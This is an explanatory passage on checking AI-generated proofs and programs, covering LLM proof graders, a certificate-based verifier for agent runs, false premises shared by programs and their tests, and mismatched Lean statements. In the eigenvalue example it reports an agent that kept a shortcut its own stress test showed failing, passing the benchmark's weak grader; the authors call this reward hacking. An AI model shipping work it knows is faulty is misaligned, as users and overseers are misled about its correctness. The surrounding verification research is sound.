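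In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to six olympiad problems and asked models to grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without these aids, which are unavailable when choosing among proofs of an unsolved problem, the best model reached 0.53.

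Disagreement among judgments is a useful warning that a proof may be wrong. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model read each proof eight times. Humans accepted 91% of the proofs in which no reading found an error, but only 68% of those in which one did. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found a trade-off between rules for combining the verdicts of three inexpensive judges that had a reference proof. When all three had to approve, about 86% of the accepted proofs were good, the highest share of any rule, while a majority vote found the most good proofs, 91% of them.

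## Choosing by running checks, and tests that share the model's mistake

A judge that only reads an agent's log can miss whatever the log leaves out, and it can't run the program the agent delivered. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that runs checks on what each run left behind and records the results in a *certificate*. In November 2026, they compared it with the judge from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on Terminal-Bench runs.

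### From an agent's account to a verdict

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v. Multiplying the matrix by v must give the same result as multiplying v by λ, apart from a small rounding error. The matrix has at most ten rows and columns, and the program must be faster than a reference version.

1. It replays the agent's recorded commands in the task's official environment, which rebuilds the files and programs the agent left behind.
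2. A language model reads the task, the log and the agent's final message, and splits the agent's account into separate claims. One claim might be that the program handles 2 × 2 matrices correctly. No check has run yet, so the results can't influence the list.
3. The model, in a fresh session, derives the acceptance conditions from the task statement and information about the starting files. Here they would include the equation and the speed requirement. It doesn't see the agent's account or final files, so the agent can't substitute an easier goal, such as passing the tests it was given. Another session looks for results that would meet every condition but fail the task, or do the task but fail a condition.
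4. Further sessions propose a way to test each condition, run the test in the rebuilt environment, and audit the evidence. The auditor can order a check to run again.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. No language model can award a pass directly.

| Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition held, on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every condition held, but some evidence was weaker, such as a reading of the code |
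| Partial | Every completed check succeeded, but at least one necessary check was impossible |
| Unverified | A check crashed or remained inconclusive, or all the evidence came from the agent's log |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence showed that a required condition failed |

"Unverified" is an *abstention*, meaning the system gives no verdict on whether the run succeeded. It ranks above "refuted", so a run for which the checks established nothing still beats one with a demonstrated fault. If all five runs of a task are unverified, the user can see that none has been confirmed. A plain score would not show this, because some run always scores highest.

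The user must then decide whether to accept an unconfirmed result. If a right result is worth g and a wrong one costs c, accepting it pays only when its chance of being right exceeds

c / (c + g).

When a mistake costs nine times as much as a success is worth, this threshold is 90%.

### Thirty tasks against 24

Sun and colleagues used recorded runs that Kwok and colleagues released, five for each of 89 tasks. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of run mattered only on the other 36.

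| Selector | Model | Credited, of 36 | Credited, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Transcript judge, best published set-up | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Certificates | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's token probabilities aren't available, so the judge had to write out its scores and couldn't use the finer expected scores that Kwok and colleagues rely on. The best published set-up had those expected scores but used a different model. Certificates beat that set-up by about two tasks.

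The scoring rule may also favour certificates. Sun and colleagues credited a task if a passing run was among those tied for first. A selector that always gave all five runs the same verdict would therefore score 36 out of 36, although a user who needs one result would still have to pick among the five. If one passing and one failing run had tied for first on ten of the 30 credited tasks, a random pick would be right on five of those ten on average, and the total would fall to 25. The judge's averaged scores probably seldom tie exactly, so the rule would help it less.

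The paper doesn't give the number of ties, and it describes the tie-breaker in two ways. Under the main text's rule, the run that violates fewer optional conditions wins, while under the appendix's rule, the run with the larger share of its conditions verified wins, which would leave fewer ties. The paper seems to have used something like the appendix's rule, because two tasks counted as misses even though every run was unverified, and a five-way tie would have earned credit. Thirty is therefore an upper limit on the number of correct single choices, and the real lead could be smaller than six.

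Sun and colleagues attribute the lead to the tight clustering of the judge's scores. Of its 180 scores on the 36 tasks, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the top two were less than 0.02 apart. Some of this clustering probably comes from the judge's formula, which turns each comparison into a share between 0.27 and 0.73. A narrow range is harmless if the scores rank the candidates correctly. But a certificate shows a developer which condition failed and how to repeat the check, which a score of 0.51 does not.

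Certifying a run took tens of minutes, while the agent needed only about three minutes and $0.02 to produce it. The judge needed about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. The agent could have made about ten more attempts in the time taken by half an hour of checking.

### A faulty program that passed the benchmark's tests

In one run of the eigenvalue task, the agent sped up its program with a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. If the top row is a, b, the program finds λ and returns the vector (b, λ − a). This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only about 16 digits. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one that breaks the shortcut:

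| | |
|---|---|
| −5.4 × 10²³ | −5.4 × 10²³ |
| −0.53 | 0.93 |

Here λ is so close to a that the computer stores both as the same number, so λ − a becomes zero. The two sides of the equation should agree, but their second entries are 0.53 and 0. The verifier refuted the run and saved the matrix as evidence.

The benchmark's grader had passed this run. Its correctness tests use only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test generates many more but never checks the answers. Sun and colleagues call the run reward hacking. "Hidden bug" may be a better name, because they demonstrate the fault with such enormous numbers. However, the agent's own stress test had also found a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix, and the agent kept the shortcut anyway. This is the only run of its kind that they document in detail. The comparison on 36 tasks used the benchmark's grades, so the verifier got no credit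 for rejecting this run.

Checks that run can still test the wrong thing. The verifier missed six tasks. On two of them, it approved a failing run because it compared the result with something the same agent had produced. In one case, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the check used the agent's repaired copy as the reference. On two other tasks, the verifier read a condition too literally and rejected the only passing run. For example, it rejected a video-processing program for importing a standard Python module because the task mentioned only three other modules. On the last two tasks, the verifier couldn't run the decisive checks, in one case because they needed an image model that the test environment couldn't run.

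A stronger model fixed some of these errors. One task was to find the document that ranks fifth in similarity to a query. GPT-5.6 Luna approved a wrong answer because it checked the answer against the agent's own ranking, which was wrong. With GPT-5.6 Terra in every role, the verifier confirmed only what the log and the file contained, and returned "partial". But Terra made the same mistakes as Luna with the database and the imported module.

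The verifier can also send failed checks back to an agent that is still working. With this feedback, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 11 of 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, up from 8. On one of those problems, the agent's first answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect, but the verifier showed analytically that it was wrong. These runs took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from the checks.

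### When the program and its tests share a false premise

Deriving conditions from the task statement does not protect against errors in the statement itself. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) added one false sentence to programming problems and left the hidden tests unchanged. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, the sentence stated that the input was already in ascending order. For LiveCodeBench, it stated that inputs had at most 100 elements. A model wrote 64 programs for each altered problem, as well as tests based on the same text. The system returned the program that passed the largest share of those tests.

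One HumanEval+ problem is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. If the list is sorted, comparing neighbours is enough. A model that wrongly assumes this works for any list might write code that compares only neighbours, then test it on the sorted list 1.0, 2.0, 2.3 with a threshold of 0.5, where it correctly returns yes. With the same threshold, the code returns no for the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.2 because it never compares 1.0 with 1.2, which are only 0.2 apart.

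A test with that second list would expose the error, but the false sentence makes the model less likely to write that test. A program that compares every pair also passes the tests with ordered lists, so the two programs tie, and the system returns whichever it sampled first.

A correct program can score lower than a wrong one. This happened in a case that He and colleagues document, where the winning program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. Since a correct program passes every correct test, at least one of the model's tests presumably expected a wrong answer.

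The *trap rate* is the share of problems on which the pool contains a correct program but the system returns a wrong one. It equals coverage minus accuracy after selection. Each cell gives the result with the original text, then with the false sentence.

| Problems and model | Accuracy after selection | Coverage | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.1%, 77.0% | 94.5%, 89.9% | 12.4%, 12.8% |
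| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.8%, 72.0% | 90.5%, 84.0% | 4.7%, 12.0% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 86.7%, 73.3% | 95.3%, 86.7% | 8.7%, 13.3% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.6%, 64.7% | 83.6%, 84.0% | 11.0%, 19.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 86.4%, 80.3% | 91.2%, 88.4% | 4.8%, 8.2% |

Across all 11 combinations of model and problem set, the false sentence lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and raised the trap rate by 4.3 points. About half of the accuracy loss therefore came from worse choices, and the other half from pools that no longer contained a correct program. The trap rate rose in every combination, although only four of the increases were individually statistically significant. All the models are old and most are small, and a newer one might detect that the sentence conflicts with the rest of the problem.

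He and colleagues measured how the false sentence affected the tests by counting how many of the lists in them were unsorted. For the 32B model on HumanEval+, the false sentence reduced the share of unsorted lists from 40.6% to 21.8%. With an irrelevant sentence in the same place, the share was 41.8%. They call the drop a blind spot, but their prompt also told the model to respect the input constraints stated in the problem, so the model was partly following instructions. When they kept the same programs and removed the false sentence only from the prompt for writing tests, the trap rate fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on which model wrote the tests.

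### Why more tests barely helped

Going from 5 tests to 30 left the 7B model's trap rate unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP. The extra tests must mostly repeat what the first ones cover, just as a model that grades its own answer several times repeats its misconception. The extra tests also lowered the trap rate by less than half a point when the problem text was correct, so the false sentence in the problem text isn't the whole reason they help so little.

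Changing how the system chose among programs helped more. He and colleagues tested this for the 7B model on HumanEval+. For the problems where a trap seemed most likely, they added programs written under a warning against convenient assumptions. Using the original tests to choose from this larger pool raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Preferring the new programs whenever their test scores were close to the best raised it by 4.1 points. Having GPT-4o-mini check each program for unjustified assumptions, and combining its verdict with the test scores, raised it by 4.7 points, or about seven problems.

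These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect, because the model wrote the additional programs from a version of the problem text without the false sentence. A developer who doesn't know that a sentence is false wouldn't have that version.

A system can also abstain where its own tests look untrustworthy. He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict traps from the test results, such as how widely the scores were spread and how many programs passed and failed exactly the same tests. They trained it on the 7B model's results and applied it to the 32B model's. When it flagged the fifth of problems with the highest predicted risk, these included 74% of the traps. But only 37% of the flagged problems were traps, so abstaining on all of them would also withhold many correct programs. The system could instead send the flagged problems to a person or to a different kind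 of check.

### Proof checkers and the statement they check

Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so if it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms. The remaining risks are a bug in Lean's core and a submission that changes the surrounding definitions or adds a forbidden assumption. Evaluators use additional tools to catch such submissions.

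Selection then needs no ranking. In the experiments with *h1* (2026), a theorem-proving system, attempts at a problem stopped at the first accepted proof. A wrong proof cannot be selected over a right one, so accuracy after selection equals coverage and cannot fall as the pool grows. If Lean rejects every attempt, the system has nothing to return, so it abstains. A rejection doesn't show that the statement is false. Lean can also time out before accepting or rejecting a proof, as it did on every *h1* attempt at one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

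But the formal statement may not match what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included, reaches a highest value somewhere in the set. A faithful Lean version must require that the set isn't empty, because the statement is false without that condition. Another version reverses the order of two phrases and says that for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, since both can be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof wouldn't show that the function reaches a highest value.

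Such errors are common even in carefully reviewed collections. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose contributors have corrected 291 that didn't match their sources. An audit of 100 statements in an early release found 14 mismatches. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard to prove, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could give a prover credit for proving too little.

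The project regularly runs automated provers on both the statements and their negations, because an unexpected proof often reveals a mistake in the wording. Asking a model to review the wording is less reliable. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical theory, three faulty statements went undetected through several rounds of AI self-review until a person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

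A statement can also be faithful to its source without addressing the question people cared about. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by becoming infinitely fast at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

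The Lean statement came from *Formal Conjectures*, so OpenAI had not written it to suit the proof. It follows the official problem, which offers four alternatives. The proof establishes two of them, both of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled.

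However, Howlett reported later that month, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI's proof uses a highly contrived force, and three mathematicians soon showed that the breakdown disappears without it. Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work had laid out the approach, defended including a force because every known fluid is subject to one. Lean could confirm the proof but could not determine which version of the problem mattered. The version without a force needed a separate proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced one in November, again with heavy use of AI.
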